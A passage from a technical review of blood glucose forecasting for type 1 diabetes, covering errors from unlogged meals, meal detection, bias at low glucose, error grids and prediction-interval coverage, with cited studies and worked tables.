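They also assume that 80% of the carbohydrate eventually reaches the blood, so a 60 g meal supplies 48 g of glucose. Absorption is fastest 40 minutes after the meal, when 26% of that glucose has arrived.

To follow a forecast through the meal, suppose the person takes no bolus, starts at a steady 120 mg/dL, and gains 3 mg/dL for each gram of carbohydrate absorbed. The sensor has no noise but lags behind blood glucose with the 11-minute time constant described earlier. The one-hour forecast is the latest reading plus half the change that would occur if the slope of the last 15 minutes continued for an hour. The rule halves the change because most rises slow down. The 3 mg/dL figure and the rule are simplifications, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact form. Glucose values and errors are in mg/dL.

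| Minutes after eating | Share absorbed | Blood glucose | Sensor reading | Forecast for one hour later | Reading one hour later | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 120 | 120 | 120 | 170 | −50 |
| 15 | 5.5% | 128 | 123 | 128 | 188 | −60 |
| 30 | 17% | 145 | 134 | 157 | 204 | −47 |
| 45 | 31% | 165 | 151 | 185 | 217 | −32 |
| 60 | 44% | 184 | 170 | 208 | 228 | −20 |

The worst forecast in the table comes 15 minutes into the meal. The hour ahead then includes the steepest part of the rise, but the sensor reading has changed by only 3 mg/dL. In the data that Jeffries and colleagues used, readings typically changed by 15 mg/dL over 15 minutes and by 26 mg/dL over half an hour. The 14 mg/dL rise in the sensor reading over the first 30 minutes of this meal would not stand out from ordinary variation.

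The forecast does not pass 180 mg/dL, the threshold for hyperglycemia, until about 45 minutes after the first bite, when blood glucose is already 165 mg/dL. If the person had logged the meal as they began to eat, a model using the absorption equation could have predicted the reading of 170 mg/dL an hour ahead, before the sensor readings had begun to change.

### Which way the forecast is wrong

An unlogged meal is one of several ways the record can differ from what the person ate. The next table applies the same absorption equation to five cases. Each error is forecast minus actual blood glucose, in mg/dL, so a negative number means the forecast was too low. Insulin does not change these errors if the model accounts for it correctly, because it then lowers the forecast and the actual glucose equally.

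| What happened | Error one hour ahead | Error two hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 60 g meal, not logged | −64 | −115 |
| 60 g meal, logged 30 minutes late | −6 | +12 |
| 60 g meal, logged as 40 g | −21 | −38 |
| 60 g meal, absorbed half as fast as assumed | +39 | +52 |
| 60 g meal, announced and dosed but not eaten | +64 | +115 |

The late-entry forecast is made when the person logs the meal. The model treats the food as just eaten, although 17% of it is already in the blood. At first it predicts too small a rise, because the real meal is already being absorbed at its fastest rate. Beyond about 75 minutes it predicts too large a rise, because it counts the absorbed carbohydrate a second time. Until the meal is logged, the forecast is far too low, as it is for any unlogged meal.

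People often misjudge the size of their meals. Daniels and colleagues cite studies in which people with diabetes were off by 20% to 59%. Logging 40 g instead of 60 g is an error of one third, toward the lower end of that range. Overestimating a meal instead makes the forecast too high.

Fat slows stomach emptying, so a pizza may raise glucose much later than the same amount of carbohydrate in white bread. The table represents this delay with a time constant of 80 minutes instead of 40. The forecast is too high for the first two hours, while a normal bolus may already be lowering glucose. But a forecast made two hours after the meal underestimates the rise over the following two hours by about 26 mg/dL, because it is based on only 20% of the carbohydrate still being to come, when the true figure is 56%.

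A meal that someone announces and doses for but doesn't eat is the most dangerous case. A child may refuse dinner after a parent has given the bolus, or a restaurant may bring the food an hour late. The forecast still includes a rise from the missing carbohydrate, so it can look safe while the insulin lowers glucose. A bolus that exactly matched this meal would eventually lower glucose by 144 mg/dL. From a starting level of 120, just over a third of that drop would cause hypoglycemia. Even as readings fall, the model may predict a recovery because it treats the recorded carbohydrate as still to be absorbed.

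### Exercise, failed infusion sets and false lows

Steady aerobic exercise such as cycling usually lowers glucose, so a forecast that leaves out the exercise tends to be too high. Short, intense efforts can raise glucose. Exercise may also affect glucose for hours, with low glucose appearing the following night.

Neumann, Zghal and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven personalized approach to predict blood glucose levels*, measured how exercise affects forecast error in 79 people with type 1 diabetes. With the best model for each person, the average 30-minute RMSE was 17.7 mg/dL. It rose to 21.3 during aerobic exercise and 18.5 during interval training, but was 16.5 during resistance training. In the two hours after exercise it was around 20 mg/dL for all three types. The models received heart rate, step counts and the intensity and duration of the exercise, and the errors would probably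 be larger without those data.

If an infusion set, the small tube that carries insulin from the pump into the skin, kinks or comes loose, the pump may log insulin that never reaches the body. The forecast then includes the effect of that missing insulin, so it is too low while glucose climbs. At first this looks much like an unlogged meal, but it requires a different response, because someone whose insulin has stopped needs a new infusion set and may develop ketoacidosis within hours.

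Lying on a glucose sensor can squeeze the tissue around it and make the reading drop when blood glucose has not changed. A model that follows the trend then predicts a further fall, and its forecast proves too low when the person rolls over and the reading recovers. These false lows also distort the scoring of forecasts, because a correct prediction of stable blood glucose would be scored as a large error if compared with the false reading.

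### What insulin and carbohydrate records add

If missing information causes much of the error after meals, supplying it should help most at those times. Jeffries and colleagues tested this by separating forecasts made within 30 minutes of a logged meal from all the others. Insulin and carbohydrate records improved accuracy more after meals than at other times. Carbohydrate records were slightly more useful than insulin records after a meal, but insulin records mattered much more after a correction bolus. The study defined a correction bolus as more than 2 units given when glucose was above 250 mg/dL. Jeffries and colleagues concluded that current models struggle after such disturbances even with these records.

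This comparison probably understates the effect of eating. The researchers filled gaps in the carbohydrate record with zeros for up to 12 hours after a valid entry, so a forecast made after an unlogged lunch counts as one with no recent meal. A forecast made 35 minutes after a logged lunch also counts as one with no recent meal, although by the absorption equation about four-fifths of the carbohydrate has yet to reach the blood.

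The benefit of carbohydrate and insulin records looks small when averaged over the whole day. Carbohydrate records alone lowered GluForecast's 30-minute error by 0.36 mg/dL, insulin records alone by 0.60, and both together by 0.71. With three logged meals a day, only about 7% of forecasts fall within half an hour of a meal, so even a large improvement in those forecasts barely changes the average.

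Once a model has the insulin record, adding carbohydrate entries reduces its forecast error by only another 0.11 mg/dL. One likely reason is that a mealtime bolus already indicates a meal. Someone who takes 6 units at 12:30 is probably about to eat, and the size of the dose gives a rough idea of how much. The model has no such clue for a completely unannounced meal, because the person enters neither the food nor a bolus.

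Much of a meal record's value may lie in its timing. *Assessment of Seasonal Stochastic Local Models for Glucose Prediction* (Prendin, Díez and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that receives the time of each meal but not its size or the insulin dose. The method sorts a person's past after-meal glucose curves into groups and fits a model to each group. Fifteen minutes after a new meal, it weights the models by how closely the first readings match each group.

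For 11 people in the OhioT1DM dataset, this method had a one-hour error of 32.0 mg/dL after meals. It was significantly more accurate than two models that used glucose alone, and not significantly different from two that also received carbohydrate amounts and insulin doses. At 30 minutes, knowing the mealtime gave no significant advantage over glucose alone. The study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit from knowing meal size, but a rough entry of "eating now" appears to improve one-hour forecasts considerably.

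### Food photographs and personal context

Two recent studies tested more detailed meal information. Both used CGMacros, a public dataset in which people without type 1 diabetes wore glucose sensors and recorded their food. The results show how useful a meal record is when nobody is taking insulin to counter the meal.

Zhang and colleagues added food photographs and nutrient records to two-hour forecasts for 44 people. Their system starts with a forecast from glucose alone and adds a correction based on the most recent meal. The size of the correction depends on the food, and a learned curve controls its timing. The curve peaked 40 to 60 minutes after the meal and fell almost to zero by three and a half hours, close to the timing expected from the Hovorka equation.

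| Information used | Error overall (mg/dL) | Error within two hours after meals (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose only | 16.9 | 28.8 |
| Glucose and photographs | 16.6 | 25.2 |
| Glucose and nutrient records | 16.6 | 24.2 |
| All three | 16.4 | 24.5 |

Nutrient records cut the forecast error by 16% after meals but by only 2% overall. Photographs achieved most of the same improvement and would be much less work for the user. Adding photographs to nutrient records did not reduce the error after meals any further.

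It is unclear how much of this gain came from the content of the photographs. Every version with meal information also received the time since the last meal, while the glucose-only version did not, and the researchers did not test timing alone. A photograph model trained to recognize types of food and one trained to estimate nutrients had almost identical errors after meals, at 25.22 and 25.17 mg/dL. Together with the results of Prendin and colleagues, this suggests that a large part of the gain came from knowing when the person ate.

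Sun and colleagues tested GlucoAgent, the language-model system described earlier, with and without meal logs, heart rate, activity and a health profile. After meals, the extra data lowered its one-hour error from 31.0 to 26.5 mg/dL. Averaged over four horizons from 30 minutes to two hours, the extra data lowered error by 2.5 mg/dL after meals and by 0.5 mg/dL both in quiet periods and after exercise. It did not lower error when a meal and exercise both came before the forecast.

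The programs GlucoAgent wrote show where the gain may have come from. In one case, the person had logged a meal three minutes before the forecast, too recently for glucose to have responded. GlucoAgent searched that person's 12 earlier meals, kept the five lunches and dinners with more than 50 g of carbohydrate, and based its forecast on the average response to them. In another case, it fitted an absorption curve to the first six readings of a glucose rise and compared the result with the same breakfast the day before.

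Chronos-2, the pretrained time-series model, received nearly the same data, but its error at one hour after meals fell only from 31.9 to 31.1 mg/dL. Part of the error after a logged meal therefore comes from models that use the record poorly. However, the test included only nine people, and personal data helped less with a smaller language model. It lowered GlucoAgent's average error by 1.4 mg/dL on Claude Opus 5 but by only 0.3 mg/dL on the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.

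Neither study helps with unrecorded meals. Photographing a meal is a way of announcing it, and someone who forgets to log lunch may also forget to photograph it.

### Detecting a meal from the sensor trace

Software can instead try to infer an unannounced meal from the glucose readings that follow it. The simplest detectors look for a fast rise by smoothing the sensor signal, calculating its slope, and reporting a meal when the slope stays above a threshold for several readings. Some run several such tests and report a meal when enough of them are positive.

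Other detectors compare the readings with what a model would predict if the person had not eaten. Daniels and colleagues built a network that estimates a range that should contain 95% of readings, given the insulin and food on record. If glucose stays above that range for 15 minutes and is rising by at least 1 mg/dL a minute, the program flags an unrecorded meal. It then estimates the carbohydrate by trying larger and larger meals in the model until the calculated glucose matches the sensor reading.

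A third approach trains a network on glucose traces with reported mealtimes. Those times are often imprecise, so Isaac, Collin and Patel (2025), in *SSM-CGM*, gave full credit for detections within a window of about 20 minutes around each reported meal and partial credit just outside it. They used the detector to fill in missing meals in an existing dataset, which is easier than detecting meals live because the software can also use later readings.

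All live detectors involve a trade-off between speed, missed meals and false detections. Ramkissoon and colleagues showed this in 2018 by running one detector at three settings on 10 simulated adults for 500 days. The most sensitive setting found 92% of meals after an average of 31 minutes, with about 1.4 false detections a day. A middle setting found 82% after 38 minutes, with one false detection every five days. The strictest setting found 54% after 43 minutes, with about one false detection every six weeks.

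Small meals and slowly absorbed meals were the hardest to detect. At the middle setting, the detector found 96% of meals with 80 to 120 g of carbohydrate but only 49% of those with 20 to 40 g. It found 89% of quickly absorbed meals, after 34 minutes on average, and 54% of slowly absorbed ones, after 57 minutes.

More complex methods have not removed the delay. In 2022, Daniels and colleagues' network detected 76% of simulated meals and snacks after 38 minutes, and 93% of its detections were correct. Across the studies that Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed in 2026, the medians were 88% of meals detected and 93% of detections correct, with typical delays of 25 to 40 minutes. Many of those results came from simulations, and the studies used different data and scoring rules.

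Höchsmann and colleagues avoided that problem by running nine published detectors on the same data from everyday life. The table shows five of them, tested on 216 meals.

| Type of detector | Meals found | False detections a day | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict vote on the rate of rise | 49% | 0.12 | 37 minutes |
| Simple rate-of-rise rule | 70% | 0.26 | 37 minutes |
| Glucose–insulin model | 77% | 0.22 | 41 minutes |
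| Trained pattern classifier | 82% | 0.38 | 44 minutes |
| Fuzzy logic (graded instead of fixed thresholds) | 90% | 2.42 | 59 minutes |

The fuzzy-logic detector found the most meals, but 174 of its 368 detections were false, compared with 16 of 182 for the glucose–insulin model. A false detection could lead an automated pump to give insulin for a meal that nobody ate, so a detector that is useful for a food diary may be unsafe for dosing.

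The participants were healthy young adults, whose glucose rises less after meals than that of people with type 1 diabetes, which makes meals harder to detect. But the researchers ignored afternoon detections, because people often failed to log their snacks, and allowed a generous time window for matching detections to meals. Both choices probably made the detectors look better than they would in daily use.

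Höchsmann and colleagues cite a delay of under 20 minutes as desirable for real-time use, but all nine detectors took much longer. Earlier detection is difficult because the first rise in glucose is small. In the 60 g example, the sensor reading has risen by less than 6 mg/dL after 20 minutes, and a detector that responded to every rise of that size would raise frequent false alarms. After 40 minutes the rise is 25 mg/dL and much easier to recognize, but the forecast has already begun to adjust to the rising trend. Detecting the meal then can still improve the forecast by adding the carbohydrate yet to be absorbed, if the estimate of meal size is roughly right.

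Signals other than glucose might shorten the delay or reduce false detections. *A personalized and automated real-time meal detection algorithm* describes a detector that combines glucose with heart rate for people who have low glucose after weight-loss surgery. The detector found a median of 78% of meals and produced fewer false detections than two glucose-only methods, though one of those methods found more meals. Ibrahim and colleagues also describe a system that recognizes eating from the movements of a wrist sensor. Those movements begin with the first bite, before glucose from the meal reaches the blood, but they cannot show how much carbohydrate the food contains.

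## Measuring bias and the largest errors

An unlogged meal makes a forecast too low, and a meal that someone doses for but doesn't eat makes it too high. RMSE treats the two errors alike because it squares them, whereas bias keeps the sign. Bias is the average of forecast minus measured glucose, so a positive bias means that forecasts are too high on average. The two measures are related by

RMSE² = bias² + variance of the errors

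If a model has an RMSE of 20 mg/dL and a bias of 5 mg/dL, removing the bias completely would lower the RMSE only to 19.4 mg/dL, so a reader who sees only the RMSE could easily miss the bias. Bias matters because it pushes all of a day's decisions in the same direction, whereas random errors partly cancel.

### Opposite biases at low and high glucose

A model can have no bias overall and still be badly biased when glucose is low. In the illustrative case used earlier, average glucose μ is 150 mg/dL, its standard deviation s is 60, and r is the correlation between the current reading and the one at the forecast horizon. The best linear forecast has zero bias over all readings. If glucose follows a bell-shaped distribution, the average error on occasions when the later reading turns out to be y is

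Bias when the reading is y = (1 − r²) × (μ − y)

The table applies this formula to a low reading of 60 mg/dL and a high reading of 250.

| Horizon | Average forecast before a reading of 60 | Bias | Average forecast before a reading of 250 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 77 | +17 | 231 | −19 |
| 60 minutes | 99 | +39 | 206 | −44 |
| 120 minutes | 132 | +72 | 170 | −80 |
| 240 minutes | 149 | +89 | 151 | −99 |

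For readings of 60 mg/dL, the average forecast made an hour earlier is 99 mg/dL, a normal level. For high readings, the forecasts are too low by a similar amount, and the two biases cancel in the overall average.

Better models have the same problem to a lesser degree. For a model that also uses insulin, food and the recent trend, (RMSE/s)² replaces 1 − r² in the formula. If s were 60 mg/dL, an RMSE of 33 mg/dL, about what GluForecast achieved one hour ahead, would give a bias of +27 mg/dL at a reading of 60 mg/dL. Glucose doesn't follow a bell curve exactly, so these figures are only a rough guide to the size of the bias.

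### Why forecasts move toward the average

The pull toward the average comes from what the model is trained to minimize. Suppose the model's inputs imply a 30% chance that glucose will be 55 mg/dL in an hour and a 70% chance that it will be 105. As with the unlogged snack described earlier, a model trained on squared error will forecast the weighted average of the possible outcomes, which is 90 mg/dL. That is 35 too high if the low happens and 15 too low if it doesn't. Training on absolute error would be worse in this case, because the forecast would be 105 and would not reflect the possible low at all.

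Low readings are also rare, so a model has few examples to learn from. Mayo, Chepulis and Paul (2019), in *Glycemic-aware metrics and oversampling techniques for predicting blood glucose levels*, counted the training readings of the six people then in the OhioT1DM dataset. Only 3.4% were below 70 mg/dL, while 34.1% were above 180. Their most accurate model overall, a linear one, had an average relative error of 10.2% when forecasting 30 minutes ahead, but 26.0% when the actual reading was below 70.

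### The forecaster's dilemma

A model with large errors at low glucose is not necessarily a bad model. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows why with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that a forecaster could know and a random part that nobody could know. One forecaster used the knowable part perfectly. Another, the "extremist", took the same forecast and always added 2.5 standard deviations.

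Over all outcomes, the perfect forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67, compared with 6.96 for the extremist, a forecaster who always predicted extremes. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the perfect forecaster's error was 2.12 and the extremist's was 1.61. Someone who examined only those outcomes would therefore have preferred the extremist.

The same can happen with glucose. In the illustrative case, subtracting 39 mg/dL from every one-hour forecast would remove the bias at a reading of 60 but raise the overall RMSE from 40 to 56 mg/dL, almost as high as the error from always predicting the average. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) warns that scoring forecasters only on extreme events gives them a reason to exaggerate.

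Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. A researcher could collect every forecast between 95 and 105 mg/dL and average the readings that followed. If that average is close to 100, the forecasts in this group are unbiased. If it is 85, the model overpredicts in this range, and developers can correct the bias.

Sorting forecast errors by the glucose level that actually occurred shows how wrong the forecast tends to be before a real low. This matters to the wearer because an unexpected low is dangerous even if no better forecast was possible. But an evaluation that sorts errors only this way cannot distinguish a faulty model from missing information. It should always report false predictions of lows alongside the errors at low glucose.

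### Why overpredicting a low is worse

Contreras, Oviedo and colleagues (2017), in *Personalized blood glucose prediction*, compare two errors of 25 mg/dL. In one, the forecast is 75 and true glucose is 50. In the other, the forecast is 150 and true glucose is 175. The second error would rarely change what anyone does, but the first could lead someone to skip the carbohydrate they need, and confusion may set in before they notice the mistake.

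Underpredicting near the low threshold is usually safer than overpredicting. If the forecast is 50 mg/dL and glucose would have been 75, the person might eat 15 g of carbohydrate they didn't need. That would raise glucose by about 36 mg/dL, to 111, based on the absorption figures used earlier for a 60 g meal.

Overprediction can also be dangerous when glucose is normal. A forecast of 220 mg/dL for someone heading to 120 could prompt a correction bolus that causes a low an hour or two later. Underprediction of high glucose is usually less urgent, but it can delay treatment when insulin delivery has failed and ketones are building up.

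### Measuring the largest errors

Researchers can describe the largest errors in several ways. The daily counts below assume one forecast every five minutes, or 288 a day.

| Measure | Definition | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | The absolute error that 95% of forecasts do not exceed | The size of the worst 14 errors a day |
| 99th percentile | The absolute error that 99% of forecasts do not exceed | The size of the worst three errors a day |
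| Mean of the worst 5% | The average absolute error among the worst 5% of forecasts | A few extreme errors averaged with many moderate ones |
| Largest error per person | The biggest absolute error in each person's test data | How often errors of that size occur |
| Errors per day above a limit | The daily number of errors larger than, say, 40 mg/dL | How far beyond the limit they go |

The largest error also depends on how long the test lasts. Suppose a model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 mg/dL. The largest error would typically be about 61 mg/dL after one day, 72 after a week and 84 after 90 days. Real errors are not independent and probably include more extreme values than a bell curve, so the largest error would grow at a different rate. Comparing the largest errors of two models makes sense only if both were tested on the same data.

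Two forecasters can have the same RMSE but very different largest errors. Imagine that each makes 1,000 forecasts, about three and a half days' worth, with an RMSE of about 20 mg/dL. Forecaster A is always wrong by 20 mg/dL, while forecaster B is wrong by 10 mg/dL in 980 cases and by about 123 mg/dL in the other 20.

| Measure | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE (mg/dL) | 20 | 20 |
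| Mean absolute error (mg/dL) | 20 | 12 |
| 95th percentile (mg/dL) | 20 | 10 |
| 99th percentile (mg/dL) | 20 | 123 |
| Mean of the worst 5% (mg/dL) | 20 | 55 |
| Largest error (mg/dL) | 20 | 123 |
| Errors above 40 mg/dL per day | 0 | 5.8 |

Models A and B have the same RMSE, but B has a lower mean absolute error and a lower 95th percentile error. The 95th percentile doesn't reflect B's large errors because they make up only 2% of its forecasts. If the 20 large errors were consecutive, they would form a single 100-minute episode in which B could forecast 173 mg/dL for someone whose glucose is heading to 50.

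A may also be unsafe. If it always overpredicts, it will forecast a normal level before every reading between 50 and 70 mg/dL. None of the measures in the table distinguishes overprediction from underprediction, so a useful report would give each measure separately for the two, and for low, normal and high glucose.

Summarizing errors across people can also hide those with the least accurate forecasts. Zhang, Que and Wang (2026), in *PMB-NN*, tested a network trained alongside a simple physiological model on 25 people. They measured upper-tail errors, but their main results are medians across people, which would stay the same even if the largest individual error doubled. With only one day of personal training data, the median person had a mean absolute error of 27 mg/dL at 30 minutes, while a quarter of people had errors of 38 mg/dL or more.

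### Error grids

Large errors are not all equally harmful, and an error grid tries to account for this. It plots each estimate against the true value and divides the chart into zones by the likely result of acting on the estimate. The original grid, which Clarke and colleagues published in 1987, has five zones. *Noninvasive Glucose Sensing In Vivo* describes them roughly as follows:

- Zone A contains estimates within 20% of the true value. It also includes cases in which both values are below 70 mg/dL.
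- Zone B contains larger errors that would not lead to the wrong treatment.
- Zone C contains errors that would lead to unnecessary treatment.
- Zone D contains dangerous failures to detect low or high glucose.
- Zone E contains estimates that confuse low glucose with high, or high with low, and would lead to the opposite of the right treatment.

Experts set the boundaries of later grids differently. In 2000, Parkes and colleagues based theirs on a survey of 100 endocrinologists. *The Progress of Glucose Monitoring* explains that they drew separate grids for type 1 and type 2 diabetes, because people with type 2 can tolerate larger errors. The Surveillance Error Grid of 2014 replaced the lettered zones with a color scale of risk.

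The newest version appears in *The Diabetes Technology Society Error Grid and Trend Accuracy Matrix* (2024). The society brought together 89 experts, who smoothed the borders of the Surveillance grid and returned to five lettered zones, which apply to both fingerstick meters and CGMs. The experts also created a matrix for judging whether a CGM shows the right rate of change. According to Healio (2025), the matrix assigns extreme risk to a sensor that greatly overestimates how fast glucose is rising, and only high risk to one that greatly underestimates it.

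The main objection to using these grids for forecasts is that they were designed to judge measurements. *Development of a neural network model for predicting glucose levels* notes that the Clarke grid was first used to compare patients' own estimates of their glucose with a reference meter. A person may act on a meter reading at once, but a forecast is about a later moment and will be replaced by a new one in five minutes. Someone who receives a wrong one-hour forecast may therefore have time to adjust, unless they have already taken insulin.

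A grid also scores each forecast on its own. If a model predicts a low correctly but places it 10 minutes late, several of its forecasts may fall in a dangerous zone even though the warning was useful. Forecasts that jump between 60 and 160 every five minutes may get some good scores by chance, but nobody could use them. *Integration of Clinical Criteria into the Training of Deep Models* (2020) uses CG-EGA, a grid method for series of values. CG-EGA checks whether successive predictions are consistent as well as accurate, and sorts them into accurate predictions, benign errors and erroneous predictions. Researchers can report the results separately for each glucose range.

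A useless model can also score well on some grid measures. Mayo and colleagues included a dummy model that always predicted the person's average glucose. None of its forecasts fell in zones C or E of the Clarke grid, a better result than any of the nine real methods achieved. The dummy never predicts an extreme, so it cannot cause the treatments that those zones describe. Its failures appear in zone D and in its share of zone A, which was 33%, compared with at least 74% for the others. Some papers report only the combined share in zones A and B, which can also hide missed lows. When 3.4% of readings are low, missing all of them reduces that share by at most 3.4 percentage points.

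### How often risky errors occur

Jeffries and colleagues applied the 2024 grid to MetaboNet-Bench. GluForecast, the best model, had 87.65% of its 30-minute forecasts in zone A, 11.82% in zone B and 0.53% in zones C to E (called risky errors in the rest of this section). At one forecast every five minutes, 0.53% is about 1.5 risky errors a day. The risky error rate was 1.37% for persistence, or 3.9 a day, and 2.59% for linear extrapolation, or 7.5 a day.

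GluForecast had a 24% lower RMSE than a persistence forecast and made 61% fewer risky errors. In this benchmark, the drop in RMSE therefore understated how much learned models reduced risky errors.

Models with almost identical RMSE could still differ in how often they made risky errors. Ridge regression had an RMSE of 22.03 mg/dL and Gluformer, a transformer designed for glucose, had 21.97 mg/dL. Ridge regression made risky errors in 0.82% of forecasts, compared with 0.64% for Gluformer, or about one more risky error every two days. The share of forecasts in zone A added less information because it ranked all eight methods in the same order as the mean absolute relative difference did.

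Forecasts made five minutes apart are nearly identical, so if one is badly wrong, the next usually is too. If a typical episode produced six risky forecasts in a row, 1.5 risky forecasts a day would amount to one half-hour episode about every four days, rather than a new danger every 16 hours. Some people would have many more episodes than others, and someone who often leaves meals unlogged might have several in one day.

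Clustering also makes GluForecast's rate less certain than its published 95% interval of 0.52% to 0.54% suggests. That interval is about as narrow as it would be if the roughly 2.6 million forecasts in the test set were independent, so it probably ignores clustering. Namazi and Shakeri instead calculated intervals by resampling whole people. With 24 test participants from the DCLP3 pump trial, the interval for their GRU network's rate of risky errors was 0.57% to 0.85%.

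### Results by glucose range and sign

Jeffries and colleagues also grouped forecast errors by the glucose level later measured. RMSE was higher at low and high glucose than in the target range, as expected if forecasts are pulled toward the average. At 30 minutes, linear extrapolation was the most accurate method in the lowest range, ahead of GluForecast. The more complex models did better at longer horizons.

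Jeffries and colleagues suggest that learned models may not generalize well to low glucose. Another explanation is the forecaster's dilemma. When glucose ends up very low, it was usually falling beforehand, and linear extrapolation projects every fall forward. It therefore does well on the falls that did continue, but it also predicts many lows that never happen. Over all readings, linear extrapolation was much less accurate than GluForecast and made almost five times as many risky errors.

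Signed errors were centered close to zero for every model except the LSTM, which predicted glucose too high at every horizon. Neither main score showed this bias. The LSTM's 30-minute RMSE was only 0.1 mg/dL higher than GluForecast's, and both models made risky errors in 0.53% of forecasts. A pump that set insulin from the LSTM's forecasts would tend to give more than one that used GluForecast's, because the LSTM's forecasts are higher.

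The same weakness at low glucose appears in a larger dataset. In *Assessing Bias in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Prediction Models*, Rodríguez León, Avilés-Pérez and colleagues (2025) trained an LSTM on T1DiabetesGranada, which has more than 22.5 million readings taken 15 minutes apart. They tested its forecasts 30 and 60 minutes ahead using RMSE, two other average errors and the Clarke grid. The scores looked satisfactory over the whole glucose range but were significantly deficient when glucose was low. They conclude that standard evaluations may overestimate what models can do. This is true for anyone relying on a model to predict lows, though some of the deficiency would remain even with the best possible model for the same inputs.

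### Children

Namazi and Shakeri's results suggest why every method in MetaboNet-Bench was less accurate for people under 20. They also show that risky errors, meaning those in zones C to E of the Parkes grid, increase faster than RMSE. The researchers trained and tested models separately on three trials of the same pump system, Control-IQ, in different age groups. The table shows one-hour results for persistence and their GRU network, with RMSE in mg/dL.

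| Trial | Ages | Persistence RMSE | GRU RMSE | GRU's skill over persistence | GRU's risky errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLP3 | 14–71 | 27.9 | 22.3 | 20% | 0.69% |
| DCLP5 | 6–13 | 37.9 | 30.7 | 19% | 2.30% |
| PEDAP | 2–5 | 37.7 | 29.5 | 22% | 2.11% |

The network improved on the persistence forecast by about the same percentage in each group. Children's glucose changed more within an hour, so the remaining error was larger. In the two younger groups, RMSE was about a third higher, but risky errors were three times as common.

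A modest rise in typical error can have this effect because it pushes many more forecasts past a fixed limit. If errors followed a bell curve, raising the RMSE from 22.3 to 30.7 mg/dL would make errors above 60 mg/dL about seven times as common. Each trial had only 20 to 24 test participants, but the intervals for the younger groups don't overlap DCLP3's.

A lower RMSE didn't always mean fewer risky errors. Among the children aged 6 to 13, the linear model ARIMAX had a lower RMSE than persistence (34.8 vs. 37.9 mg/dL), but a higher share of its forecasts were risky (2.93% vs. 2.69%). The difference in risky forecasts is small enough to be due to chance.

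### Training models to care about extremes

If squared error causes the pull toward the average, developers can train the model to minimize a different measure of error. Contreras and colleagues used a version of squared error that multiplies the penalty by up to 2.5 when a forecast is above a low reading, and by up to 2 when it is below a high one. In the earlier example, with a 30% chance of 55 mg/dL and a 70% chance of 105, the full 2.5 penalty would lower the best forecast from 90 to 79. The forecast would then be 26 mg/dL too low in the 70% of cases where no low follows, so the larger penalty introduces a bias.

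With this penalty, 98.31% of the two-hour forecasts that Contreras and colleagues made for 100 simulated patients fell in zones A and B of the Clarke grid. The remaining 1.69% would still be about five forecasts a day, and real patients are harder to predict.

Another method is to give the model more examples of lows. Mayo and colleagues added artificial examples resembling the rare ones to the training data of a small neural network. Its relative error below 70 mg/dL was 12.5%, compared with 26.0% for the best model overall. But extra examples make lows seem more common than they are, and the network was not among the five most accurate methods in the normal range. The test involved only six people.

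Wolff, Schaathun and colleagues (2025), in *Blood Glucose Prediction Algorithms Require Clinically Relevant Performance Criteria Beyond Accuracy*, compared five methods on the OhioT1DM dataset. The data-driven model with the lowest RMSE predicted glucose events such as lows and highs poorly. Ridge regression trained with a custom loss function that gave more weight to clinically critical cases predicted events better. Wolff and colleagues argue that models that keep predicting target-range values can get a low RMSE because most readings are in that range.

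One proposed composite score combines RMSE, event prediction and temporal gain, which measures how early the forecast anticipates changes in glucose. A single score makes ranking easier, but two models with very different weaknesses can get the same score. Namazi and Shakeri kept their measures separate for that reason.

Training with a loss function designed for glucose doesn't reliably help. Namazi and Shakeri trained the same network, PatchMLP, with and without one. In IOBP2, a trial of a different automated pump in people aged 6 to 79, this loss function raised the one-hour RMSE from 25.9 to 27.9 mg/dL, the highest of any trained model, but lowered the share of risky errors from 1.39% to 1.06%, the lowest of all the models. The share of risky errors also fell in PEDAP, but it rose slightly in DCLP3 and from 2.36% to 2.74% in DCLP5.

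Zhang, Que and Wang found that a change in training could affect errors in one glucose range without significantly changing the overall error. They added a term that fitted the physiological model directly to measured glucose, and gave less weight to agreement between that model and the network. When basal insulin records were available, errors fell for glucose above 180 mg/dL at all three forecast horizons, from 30 minutes to two hours. The overall error did not change significantly, so reporting it alone would have hidden this improvement.

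### Severe lows missing from the training data

Reweighting cannot help when the training data contain no severe lows. *Group-Based Blood Glucose Forecasting in Type 1 Diabetes* (Villalonga, 2026) compared three ways of training LSTM networks to forecast glucose one and two hours ahead: a general model trained on all participants, a personal model trained on one individual, and a group model trained on people with similar glucose patterns. An automatic clustering method sorted the participants into six groups.

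Group models matched or beat personal models in 75% of cases. They also beat the general model for groups with well-controlled glucose. Personal models failed to predict severe lows in people with good control because those people's records contained too few such events to learn from. Group models avoided this failure by learning from severe lows in other members of the group.

A model trained on one person's data can have a low average error because that person's glucose is steady, yet still fail the first time they have a severe low. Testing it on more of their data may not reveal the problem, because data without severe lows can't show how accurate the model is during one.

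## Prediction intervals and low-glucose alarms

A forecast of 100 mg/dL is reassuring if errors are usually below 10 mg/dL, but not if they often reach 50. A single number doesn't show how large the error is likely to be, so some models also output a range of likely glucose values. Ideally the range is wide when the forecast is likely to be wrong. An alarm can then sound when the bottom of the range is below 70 mg/dL, even if the forecast is normal.

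### Coverage overall and after meals

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future glucose reading with a stated probability. Coverage is the share of readings that fall inside their intervals. A model is calibrated if its coverage matches the stated probability at every level, so that its 90% intervals contain 90% of readings and its 50% intervals contain half.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of a person's past readings is a reasonable 90% interval for almost any future moment, but it is far too wide to act on. Researchers therefore also report how wide the intervals are, and narrower intervals are better as long as they still contain the stated share of readings.

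Coverage is an average, so it can hide failures in particular situations. Suppose a model's 90% intervals contain exactly 90% of readings over a month. Quiet periods make up 85% of the time, and coverage during them is 96%. The remaining 15% of the time follows meals, and coverage then must be

(0.90 − 0.85 × 0.96) / 0.15 = 0.56

After meals, 44% of readings fall outside the prediction interval, although its stated miss rate is 10%.

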